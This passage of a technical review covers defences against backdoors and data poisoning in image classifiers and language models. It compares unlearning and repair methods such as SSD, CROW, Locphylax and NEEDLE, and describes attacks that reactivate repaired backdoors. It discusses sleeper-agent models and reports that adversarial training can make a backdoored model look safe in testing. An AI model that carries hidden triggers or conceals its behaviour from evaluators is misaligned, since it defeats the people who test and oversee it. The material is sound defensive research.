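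No method fully removed the attack on chosen test images or the "Disney" backdoor. The evidence on chosen images is weaker than it looks, because the attack itself had failed on 71 of the 100 images the researchers tried. Their figures also show that SCRUB raised accuracy from 69.6% to 84.2% against the accuracy attack, although they write that it completely fails there.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer little advantage over retraining. One reason they suggest is that poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones do, so undoing their effect takes more computation than the budget allows. In a simple classifier built on ResNet-18 features, removing poisoned examples required a much larger change to the weights than removing the same number of random clean examples.

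They also suggest that poison moves the weights in a direction that clean data does not affect. In a linear regression, the gradients from clean examples were almost perpendicular to the change needed to undo the poison. This would explain why continued training leaves some poison in place. However, the regression used the accuracy attack, which continued training handled best in the real network. The idea also does not explain why gradient ascent and NegGrad+ failed, since both use the poisoned examples directly.

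*MUBox* (2025) also found that the success of unlearning methods varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. It compared the methods on a ResNet-18 poisoned with either wrong labels or a backdoor, again with all the poisoned data identified.

### When only part of the poison is known

A developer who checks a random sample of the training data will find only some of the poisoned examples. Goel and colleagues define corrective unlearning as removing the effect of all the manipulated examples when only a fraction of them is known. They varied this fraction from 10% to 100% and measured how often the repaired network correctly labeled images affected by the manipulation. In one test, 500 CIFAR-10 images had a small white patch and a wrong label. In the other, half of the cat images and half of the dog images had their labels swapped.

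Retraining did not help against the patch until at least 80% of the poisoned images were known, and continuing to train on the remaining data also did poorly. SSD restored the correct labels with only 10% known. Retraining worked steadily better against the swapped labels as more of them became known, while SSD did not help at all.

SSD avoids the remaining poison because it does not train on anything. It estimates the importance of each weight θ_i from the squared gradients of the loss, once over the known poison (F_(U,i)) and once over the whole training set (F_(D,i)). If F_(U,i) > αF_(D,i), it changes the weight to

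θ_i · min(λF_(D,i)/F_(U,i), 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important for the poison as for the whole training set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while one that is five times as important stays the same. The whole training set still includes the undiscovered poison, but too little of it to change the average much.

Goel and colleagues found that a few weights had importance ratios as high as 800 in the patch test, while every ratio was below 200 in the swapped-label test. A patch backdoor seems to depend on a few weights that SSD can shrink, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. Removing the patch backdoor with SSD also lowered accuracy on other images, by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

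SCRUB mostly failed against the patch, but it worked well on medical scans with only two classes, even when much of the poison was unknown. With two classes, a network that moves away from the wrong label can only move towards the right one.

Schoepf and Foster, who had helped to develop SSD, tried to reduce the damage. They suspected that SSD shrinks some weights by mistake when its estimate of F_(D,i) is too close to zero. If the true value is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, the ratio is a hundred times too high. They therefore replaced the squared gradients with a measure that produces fewer extreme values, the average sensitivity of the output's length to each weight:

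Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_k |∂‖f(x_k; θ)‖₂ / ∂θ_i|

They also automated the choice of α and λ. Their search uses the drop in the network's accuracy on the known poison's planted labels to estimate how much of the unknown poison it has removed, then adds a safety margin.

The new method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for SSD, which sometimes lowered it by as much as 20. It also healed an average of 93.7% of the poison, compared with 83.4% for SSD. These averages cover tests in which 0.2% to 2% of the data was poisoned and anywhere from one to all of the poisoned images were known.

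These successes may not extend beyond fairly simple triggers. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD did not remove their Gaussian poisons from the image network at any setting they tried, even when all the poison was known. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. Schoepf and Foster's version might do better, but the failure on swapped labels also suggests that shrinking a few weights works only when the poison's effect is concentrated in them.

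### Abuse of deletion requests

Companies also use unlearning to comply with privacy laws, so outsiders can request deletions. Some approximate methods guarantee that the result is close to a retrained model, but the approximation error accumulates with each deletion, and the company has to retrain once it passes a set limit. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues in which the attacker contributes data whose deletion causes unusually large errors, so the company has to retrain more often and unlearning saves much less work. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that deletion requests can also activate a dormant backdoor. A model that passed its tests therefore needs testing again after a deletion.

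## Removing backdoors from generative language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built the first sleeper agents to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They tried three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three, and they persisted most in the largest models.

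The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. Developers who do not know the trigger mostly find prompts that lack it, so the training penalises the model for misbehaving without the trigger. The model can avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact trigger. It then looks safe in testing but still has the backdoor. It may also stop responding to the inexact triggers that often helped the Haystack scanner detect a backdoor.

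Later tests of supervised fine-tuning on clean data gave very uneven results. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tried it on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a Mistral model, the attack success rate of the one-word trigger "cf" fell from 90.2% to 1.6%, but a passage from *Romeo and Juliet* still worked as a trigger every time. In a Llama 3 model, the phrase "Current year 2024" also still worked every time.

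*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning on 200 clean examples removes backdoors that make Llama 2 models refuse ordinary requests. Updating all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model left the average attack success rate (ASR) at about 82%. Updating only a LoRA adapter lowered it to 52%, perhaps because the learning rate was 20 times as high.

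### Overwriting a known trigger or behaviour

A defender who knows the trigger can overwrite the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger but keep their normal answers, much as Wang and colleagues did with image classifiers. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025), by Haoran Li and colleagues, extends this approach to unknown triggers with a method called SANDE. The defender uses the known target behaviour to train a simulated trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger.

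Overwriting can fail even with the real trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested it on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, using general instructions as the ordinary prompts. It reduced the ASR to at most 1% for backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but the ASR was still 84% to 92% for a backdoor that made the model insert a secret key into program code. The general instructions probably contained too few coding requests to show the model how to behave when writing code, so a defender needs suitable prompts as well as the trigger.

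Overwriting the refusal backdoors raised the share of harmful test prompts that drew harmful answers by 12 to 19 percentage points, probably because training the models not to refuse after the trigger also weakened their ordinary refusals.

BEEAR, published by Zeng and colleagues in 2024, requires the defender to know the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger. It searches for a change that produces the behaviour when applied to the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model). It then fine-tunes the model to answer safely despite that change. I-BAU repairs image classifiers in much the same way, but searches for a change to the pixels.

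Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues compared BEEAR with other repairs on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests when triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean writing style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the ASR followed by the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which plants a second backdoor and then removes it.

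| Repair | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% / 5.3 | 92.9% / 5.2 | 77.8% / 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% / 5.4 | 87.9% / 5.4 | 24.2% / 5.3 |
| CROW | 75.8% / 5.2 | 90.9% / 5.3 | 76.8% / 4.9 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% / 1.6 | 58.6% / 4.7 | 16.2% / 4.6 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% / 5.4 | 7.1% / 5.4 | 2.0% / 5.2 |

BEEAR's low ASR for the random string is weak evidence that it removed the backdoor. The repair left the model barely able to hold a conversation, and a model that damaged gives few useful answers to harmful requests whether or not the backdoor remains.

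### Consistency between layers

CROW, which Min and colleagues published in 2025, does not require the defender to know the trigger or the target behaviour. It fine-tunes the model on clean text with an extra penalty that grows when the activations of consecutive layers point in different directions. The idea is that a trigger disrupts the usual gradual change from one layer to the next, so training the model to keep that change smooth should weaken the trigger's effect.

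CROW hardly affected the three backdoors in Iwahana and colleagues' test. In Kim and colleagues' test, it reduced the average ASR of six attacks on Gemma 3 from 99.5% to 5.0%, but the model's scores on capability tests fell by 14.8% and its rate of harmful answers rose by 19.8 percentage points. On Qwen3, the average ASR was still 63.3% after CROW.

The designers of competing methods ran these tests. CROW might do better with other settings, but a defender who does not know the trigger could not tell which settings to use.

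### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If different backdoors in a model rely on some of the same internal mechanisms, removing one may weaken the others. A defender could then plant a backdoor with a known trigger and train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope of disabling an unknown backdoor too. Lin and colleagues built their method, Locphylax, on this idea. It has two stages:

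1. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples and on examples with two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both triggers lead to a harmless answer, "What can I say".
2. Fine-tune the model again on clean examples and on examples with the new triggers, this time with the correct answers.

The loss in the first stage is L_inj + αL_cluster. L_inj is the ordinary loss on all the examples. L_cluster pulls the two new triggers together in the model's last layer:

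L_cluster = Σ_k Σ_m (1/|I_k|) Σ_(i∈I_k) ‖h_i − μ_m‖²

Here *k* and *m* each take the values 1 and 2, I_k is the set of examples with trigger *k*, h_i is the last-layer activation vector of example *i*, and μ_m is the average vector for trigger *m*. Each example's vector therefore moves towards both averages. The constant α is a power of ten that gives the two losses the same order of magnitude. For example, if the losses start at 3 and 400, α is 0.01.

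In one experiment, the attacker's trigger "Current year: 2024" made a Qwen2.5 model start its answers with "Aha". After Lin and colleagues planted two triggers of their own, with their own answer, the last-layer activations for all three triggers lay close together, and the planted answer began to replace the attacker's. The second stage of their method trains the model to stop giving the planted answer, which should also remove its response to the unknown trigger.

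The table shows the average ASR for three triggers: a word, a phrase and the *Romeo and Juliet* passage. Fine-mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model before fine-tuning. PDB adds a defensive backdoor that the defender keeps and activates while the model is in use.

| Repair | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
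| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Attention distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax did not lower average clean accuracy in any of the three models. The attack success rate (ASR) after its use was at most 8.25% when the attacker had edited the weights directly or manipulated the rewards in reinforcement learning. In another test, the backdoored models refused a harmful request and then answered it. Locphylax reduced the ASR from at least 96% to zero, though the researchers used only 26 examples.

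The main test was easier than repairing a general assistant because the models classified film reviews as positive or negative and the defender had clean examples of the same task.

### The dummy backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues applied a simpler version of the idea to models that answer general requests. They planted one backdoor, with the trigger "BadMagic", using 200 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests containing that trigger.

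To check whether different backdoors affect a model in similar ways, they calculated the average change in activations that each trigger causes in each layer:

TAC_l(t) = average over x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)]

They compared these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a string and a writing style. This does not prove that the backdoors share a mechanism, because all of them made the model answer harmful requests, and the similar answers might explain the similar activations.

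The repair reduced the ASR of the unknown backdoors in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models from between 55% and 93% to at most 7.1%. In another experiment, the defender added the dummy examples to training data that already contained three unknown backdoors. Removing the dummy backdoor then left all three with an ASR of at most 4%. The main side effect was on the Mistral model, whose MT-Bench score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 when the defender repaired it after training.

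Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on refusals without planting a dummy backdoor left a much higher ASR, so planting one did help. In the Llama 3.1 model with the random-string backdoor, though, the two backdoors may have overlapped from the start. Before the defender planted anything, "BadMagic" made this model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. Strange strings in general seem to have activated the attacker's backdoor, so overwriting "BadMagic" may have weakened it directly. Overlap does not explain the success against the writing-style and sentence-structure backdoors, because "BadMagic" activated those in fewer than 10% of the Llama model's answers.

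The defender also has to guess what the backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Yet Locphylax worked with a planted answer that was unrelated to the attacker's. Its clustering loss or the narrower task might explain the difference. Neither group tested an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to make the backdoor's activations differ from those of a dummy backdoor.

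### When removing one backdoor removes others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effects of removing a backdoor spread. They planted eight backdoors together in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger consisted of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two triggers switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two produced the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to upper or lower case.

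They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text for 20 steps. In 1% of the passages (only about 200), they inserted that backdoor's trigger but kept the original continuation.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also disabled the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. Removing other kinds of backdoors had the least effect on the two fixed-sentence backdoors, whose average ASR was close to 100% afterward. Training on the same web text without any triggers left all eight backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

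To find out why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each one changed the model's internal activations. Let d_i^(l) be the average change that removal *i* causes in component *l*, which is an attention head or an MLP layer. The distance between two removals is

CASD_(i,j) = Σ_l |d_i^(l) − d_j^(l)|

If one removal changes three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and another changes them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.3. For example, the researchers used prompts with the French trigger to measure the distance between removing the French backdoor directly and removing another backdoor. The French ASR stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. Across all the backdoors, the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models.

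This measure helps explain the results but cannot guide a repair. To compute it, a defender would need prompts containing the unknown trigger and a model with the backdoor already removed. It also compares only the sizes of the changes in activations, so two removals could have a distance of zero and still move the activations in different directions.

The shared form of the triggers is a more serious limitation. As Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, the models may simply have learned to ignore three rare words in the middle of a sentence. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor.

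Bouger and colleagues also tested Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had deliberately planted French and German backdoors during pretraining. Removing one of these disabled the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, weakened both. This supports their proposal that developers could plant and remove their own backdoors as a precaution, although the researchers did not test this defence against a separate attacker.

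Removing a backdoor that the defender planted does not always remove the original. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) adapted a plant-and-remove defence from image models to a retriever, a model that selects documents for an AI system to read. The defence removed the planted backdoor but not the original. A defender can measure the planted backdoor's ASR because its trigger is known, but an ASR of zero is not evidence that the unknown backdoor is gone.

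### Attention layers and MLP layers

Li and Kim also planted backdoors, but used them to find the parts of the model that an unknown backdoor depends on. They poisoned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model has 32 blocks, each with an MLP layer and an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. They then undid parts of the weight changes that the poisoning had caused.

| Weight changes undone | Backdoor |
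|---|---|
| All attention layers | Still works |
| All MLP layers | Gone |
| MLP layers in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks | Still works |
| MLP layers in 12 or more consecutive blocks | Gone |
| MLP and attention layers in 4 to 6 consecutive blocks | Gone |

Li and Kim conclude that the MLP layers store the link between the trigger and the behaviour, while the attention layers amplify the trigger's signal. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the MLP changes between blocks, so it does not depend on a fixed sequence of steps. In Wu and Wang's small digit classifier, by contrast, switching off two neurons was enough to remove the backdoor.

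In their experiments, undoing the MLP changes in 12 blocks removed the backdoor, even though the other 20 blocks kept their MLP changes. This does not support their stronger suggestion that a change in any single block can activate the backdoor.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, attention at first seems to play a larger role. They disabled individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, by making them spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. In the most sensitive layer, disabling a single head reduced the ASR of the attacker's trigger by about 40%. After they planted their own triggers, the reduction was 72% to 99%.

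The two findings are compatible. Li and Kim returned the attention layers to their state before the poisoning, and normal attention layers can still pass on information about a trigger. Lin and colleagues stopped the attention heads from selecting any information.

### A signature from planted backdoors

To find suspicious MLP channels, Li and Kim make six pairs of models from the suspect one. They fine-tune one model in each pair on clean data and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor. Each pair has a different trigger and target, such as "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!" Subtracting the weights of the clean model from those of the backdoored one gives Δ_i, the effect of planting backdoor *i*. A backdoor that was already in the suspect model is present in both, so it should largely cancel out. The score of channel *j* is

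s_j = (1/N) Σ_i ‖Δ_(i,j)‖ + λ · average over pairs i < k of max{0, cos(Δ_(i,j), Δ_(k,j))}

The first term is high if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot. The second is high if different backdoors change it in the same direction. N is 6 and λ is 0.01.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the defender resets the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels to random values. If the backdoor is in an adapter and the defender can change only the adapter, the defender instead sets 35% of its MLP changes to zero. In both cases, fine-tuning on about 200 clean examples then repairs the damage. The table gives the average ASR of five attacks.

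| Llama 2 model and target | Before repair | CROW | Li and Kim, all weights | Li and Kim, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, insults | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion, insults | 52.4% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 billion, refusals | 82.0% | 51.4% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 13 billion, refusals | 87.7% | 68.4% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The results for insults partly reflect weak attacks, since two of the five had an ASR below 7% before repair. The repair did not fully restore the model's abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 17.6% of a set of school maths problems after a repair that updated all its weights, compared with 23.0% for a clean model and 13.6% for the backdoored one.

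Using several planted backdoors helped. For one refusal backdoor, the ASR after repair fell from 40.9% with one planted backdoor to 10.7% with six. But this does not show that different backdoors share a signature. Li and Kim got an ASR of 10.3%, slightly lower than with the full score, when they scored the channels only by how much they changed, but 77.0% when they used only the agreement between backdoors. The method may work mainly because it resets the channels that change most when someone plants a backdoor, whether or not they change in the same direction each time.

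The repair was less effective on newer models. When Kim and colleagues tested it against six attacks, the average attack success rate after the repair was still 37.6% in Gemma 3 and 27.8% in Qwen3.

### Steering and removing a direction

A defender can also change a model's activations while it runs, a technique called activation steering. CS-ADS (Zhong et al., 2026) steers the activations away from backdoored outputs as the model generates its answer. Kim and colleagues point out that such defences slow the model down and often require a clean reference model.

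Their own method, NEEDLE, permanently changes the weights without further training. It requires the trigger, which the defender might get from a scanner such as Bullwinkel and colleagues'. The defender averages the model's activations as it answers prompts with the trigger, and does the same for prompts without it. The defender then takes the difference between the two averages, removes the part parallel to the no-trigger average, and scales the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction *b*.

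Anthropic's linear probes used a direction similar to *b* to detect triggered prompts. NEEDLE instead stops each layer from adding anything along *b*. Simply removing *b* from the weights would do this, but *b* overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma model, removing *b* raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points.

NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix R, and changes each layer's output weights W to

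W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector *u* is the part of *b* that lies outside the refusal directions. After the change, the layer's output has no component along *b*, and its components along the refusal directions stay the same.

In two dimensions, suppose that the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and *b* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *u* is (0, 0.8), and a column of weights (1, 1) becomes (1, −0.75). The column's first entry, which is its refusal part, is unchanged. Its dot product with *b* is now 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so it has no component along the backdoor direction.

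The method edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it adjusts the MLP weights to correct any effect of the earlier edits on refusals. In the same Gemma model, these steps together reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 5.8 percentage points. The table shows averages over six attacks, and its capability columns give the change in test scores relative to the backdoored model.

| Repair | ASR, Gemma 3 | ASR, Qwen3 | Capability, Gemma 3 | Capability, Qwen3 |
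|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Overwriting the known trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
| Li and Kim | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

The comparison favours NEEDLE because only NEEDLE and overwriting use the trigger. NEEDLE's advantage over overwriting comes entirely from the code backdoors, which NEEDLE removed completely. Overwriting did as well or better against the insult backdoors and nearly all the refusal backdoors, though in most cases the models gave more harmful answers afterwards.

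Backdoors that cause refusals were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% after the repair. Their direction lies close to the refusal directions, so *u* is short and the method can safely remove little of *b*. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests might be hard to remove for the same reason, since it also acts on refusals, but none of Kim and colleagues' six attacks was of this kind.

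## How repairs are tested and why repaired models relapse

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair shows only that the original trigger no longer produces the target behaviour on the inputs tested, and the model may still retain what it learned from the poison. Two studies from 2024 reactivated backdoors in networks that had passed as repaired, one by changing the trigger slightly and the other by briefly retraining the network.

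### Small changes to the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of seven attacks and repaired the networks with 2,500 clean images. They then searched for a small change to each trigger that would make it work again. The change was the same for every image and shifted no pixel value by more than 5% of its range. In one version, the attacker could see the repaired network's weights, and in the other could only submit images and read the scores.

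The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the seven attacks. Before repair, this average was 98.3%. SAU is an unlearning method that, like I-BAU, trains the network on images altered to cause errors.

| Repair | Original trigger | Changed trigger, weights visible | Changed trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Attention distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
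| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |

These figures overstate how much of the backdoor was left, because small changes to an image can also fool a network that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the same search with the weights visible succeeded on 85.0% of attempts against clean networks and 93.9% against repaired ones. With queries only, it succeeded on 57.0% against clean networks and 59.9% against repaired ones. The gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the search with visible weights fooled clean networks 39.8% of the time and repaired ones 71.0%.

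Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for traces of the backdoor inside the repaired networks. They selected the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images across networks, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical activations. If S_D is the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one in some layer, and S_C is a clean network's, the layer's score is

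(S_D − S_C) / (1 − S_C)

The average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient. For example, a layer with S_D = 0.85 and S_C = 0.4 scores 0.75, so the repaired network is much closer to the backdoored network than to the clean one. FST had a high coefficient despite its ASR of 2.4%, so it may have changed the network's features less than it was designed to. Only researchers can calculate the coefficient, because it requires the real trigger and a comparable clean network.

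A defender could add random noise to every incoming image to disrupt the changed trigger. But when the noise was strong enough to lower the query-only attack's ASR on FST from 83% to 58%, the network's clean accuracy was only 67%.

### Relearning from a few examples

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how easily a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They fine-tuned it for five epochs on 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. The rest had the trigger and the attacker's label, and numbered less than 1% of the poisoned images in the original training data, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 network with 5% poison. This fine-tuning brought the average ASR back up to about 82% in networks repaired with adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in those repaired with FST, the group's own earlier method.

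Clean networks given the same training kept a low ASR, which shows that five epochs on so few examples cannot teach the backdoor from scratch. The repaired networks had therefore kept part of it. This is better evidence of a dormant backdoor than the changed triggers, which also fooled many clean networks. The same relapse could happen by accident if an owner repaired a model and later fine-tuned it on new data from the same contaminated source.

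Relapse is not inevitable. When Min and colleagues repaired networks with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the relearning test.

They also built small, image-specific changes that imitate the effect of the extra training without altering the weights. Adding these changes to triggered images raised the ASR by 66 points on average. Changes designed for one repair reached an average ASR of 32.1% on networks repaired in other ways. The changes hardly worked on clean networks, but this control is weaker than it looks because the researchers had optimised them not to work on a network repaired with the real trigger, which stood in for a clean one.

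### Why the backdoor returns so quickly

To explain the relapse, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired network, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The attack success rate (ASR) was measured on mixtures of the repaired network and the backdoored one. For most repairs, the ASR was above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80%. Most repairs seem to stop soon after the ASR becomes low, so a little training back toward the backdoored network undoes them.

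Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further away. At each step it calculates the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network than the current weights W are:

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

The training data consists of clean images and images with a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted point, whose distance from W is set by the constant ρ. The loss there is therefore higher, and the gradient keeps moving W away after W's own attack success rate (ASR) has become low. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reconstructed triggers did not prevent a relapse.

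On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, PAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of four attacks from 99.1% to 2.2%, and the relearning test raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after relearning was 7.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. They suggest that defenders who do not know the attack choose a value of ρ that keeps clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%.

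### Repair as deliberate forgetting

Zhu, Hu and colleagues approach the problem through continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. A network often loses an old task when it learns a new one, and it tends to lose more when the tasks are similar. Researchers in that field usually try to prevent this "catastrophic forgetting", but a defender wants it to happen to the backdoor. The 2026 study treats the ordinary task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks in a row. It calls the repair complete if the final network f_u gives the same outputs as a clean network f_c on clean and triggered inputs alike:

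f_u(x) = f_c(x)

Requiring a repaired network to classify a triggered stop sign as a clean network would is a stricter standard than requiring a low attack success rate (ASR).

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θ_c the weights after training on the ordinary task, and θ_b the weights after training on the backdoor. Using an approximation in which a network's outputs change linearly with its weights, the researchers derive two conditions for the repair examples. The examples' gradients should be parallel to θ_b − θ_c, the change that planted the backdoor, so that training can reverse it. They should also be perpendicular to θ_c − θ₀, the change that taught the ordinary task, so that training does not disturb that task. On this account, repaired models relapse because existing repairs correct their predictions without reversing the weight change that planted the backdoor. The two conditions conflict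 when a trigger resembles the ordinary features of an image, because the directions of the two weight changes then overlap.

Triggered images with correct labels would be good examples for repairing a backdoored network, but the defender has none. The repair method BI-BAU builds substitutes by altering clean images so that the backdoored network assigns them to the target class while a clean network would still recognise them. The defender has no clean network either, so BI-BAU uses the network under repair as an estimate of one. It alternates between improving the altered images and improving the network. If the target class is unknown, it looks for alterations that cause any error.

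When BI-BAU updates the weights θ on an altered image x̃ with correct label y, it minimises

ℓ(f_θ(x̃), y) + γ₁/(1 + d_u) + γ₂d_c, where d = (θ_b − θ)ᵀF(θ_b − θ)

The matrix F measures how much each weight matters for a set of images, so *d* is the distance from the backdoored weights, with changes to important weights counting most. F is computed from the altered images for d_u and from the clean images for d_c. The second term falls as the weights that matter for the altered images move away from their backdoored values. The third term rises if the weights that matter for the clean images also move away from theirs.

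The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. "Relearning" in the table means the kind of test Min and colleagues used.

| Repair | ASR after repair | ASR after relearning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | – | 90.3% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 27.2% | 53.0% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 17.1% | 51.4% | 86.3% |
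| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |

BI-BAU did almost as well as the repair that used the real trigger, but it lost about six points of clean accuracy. PAM did much worse than in its designers' tests. Zhu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to its reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the real trigger blends with ordinary features. That does not explain the result for the patch trigger, where PAM's ASR after relearning was 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in the earlier study. Different settings may be responsible.

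Even the repair that used the real trigger relapsed to 70.8% against one attack that disguises its trigger as a reflection. A relearning test may therefore partly measure how easy a backdoor is to learn, so it needs a clean network as a control for every trigger. The backdoor existence coefficient is not a reliable substitute for the test. For the warping attack, SAU and BI-BAU had almost identical coefficients, but the ASR after relearning was 96.1% for SAU and 12.8% for BI-BAU.

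The method also worked on a vision transformer and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, but the researchers have not tested it on language models.

### What the ASR leaves out

The ASR can be misleading even before a model relapses. Suppose a backdoor makes a chat model answer every triggered request with "I cannot help with that." If the repaired model answers "Sorry, we can't do that" instead, a test that searches for the original sentence gives an ASR of 0%, though the user still gets no help. A model that produces gibberish would also pass. A better test compares how often the model gives useful answers to the same prompts with and without the trigger.

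*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a classifier's robust accuracy as the share of triggered images that it labels correctly. On datasets with more classes, repaired classifiers tended to give more of the triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

Wu and colleagues also report a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1] / 2

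ΔASR and ΔCA are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy. A repair that cuts the ASR from 95% to 3% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90.5% scores 0.95. Doing nothing scores 0.5, but a repair that ruins the same network, cutting its ASR to 0% and its clean accuracy to 10%, scores 0.57.

### Weighing a clean twin

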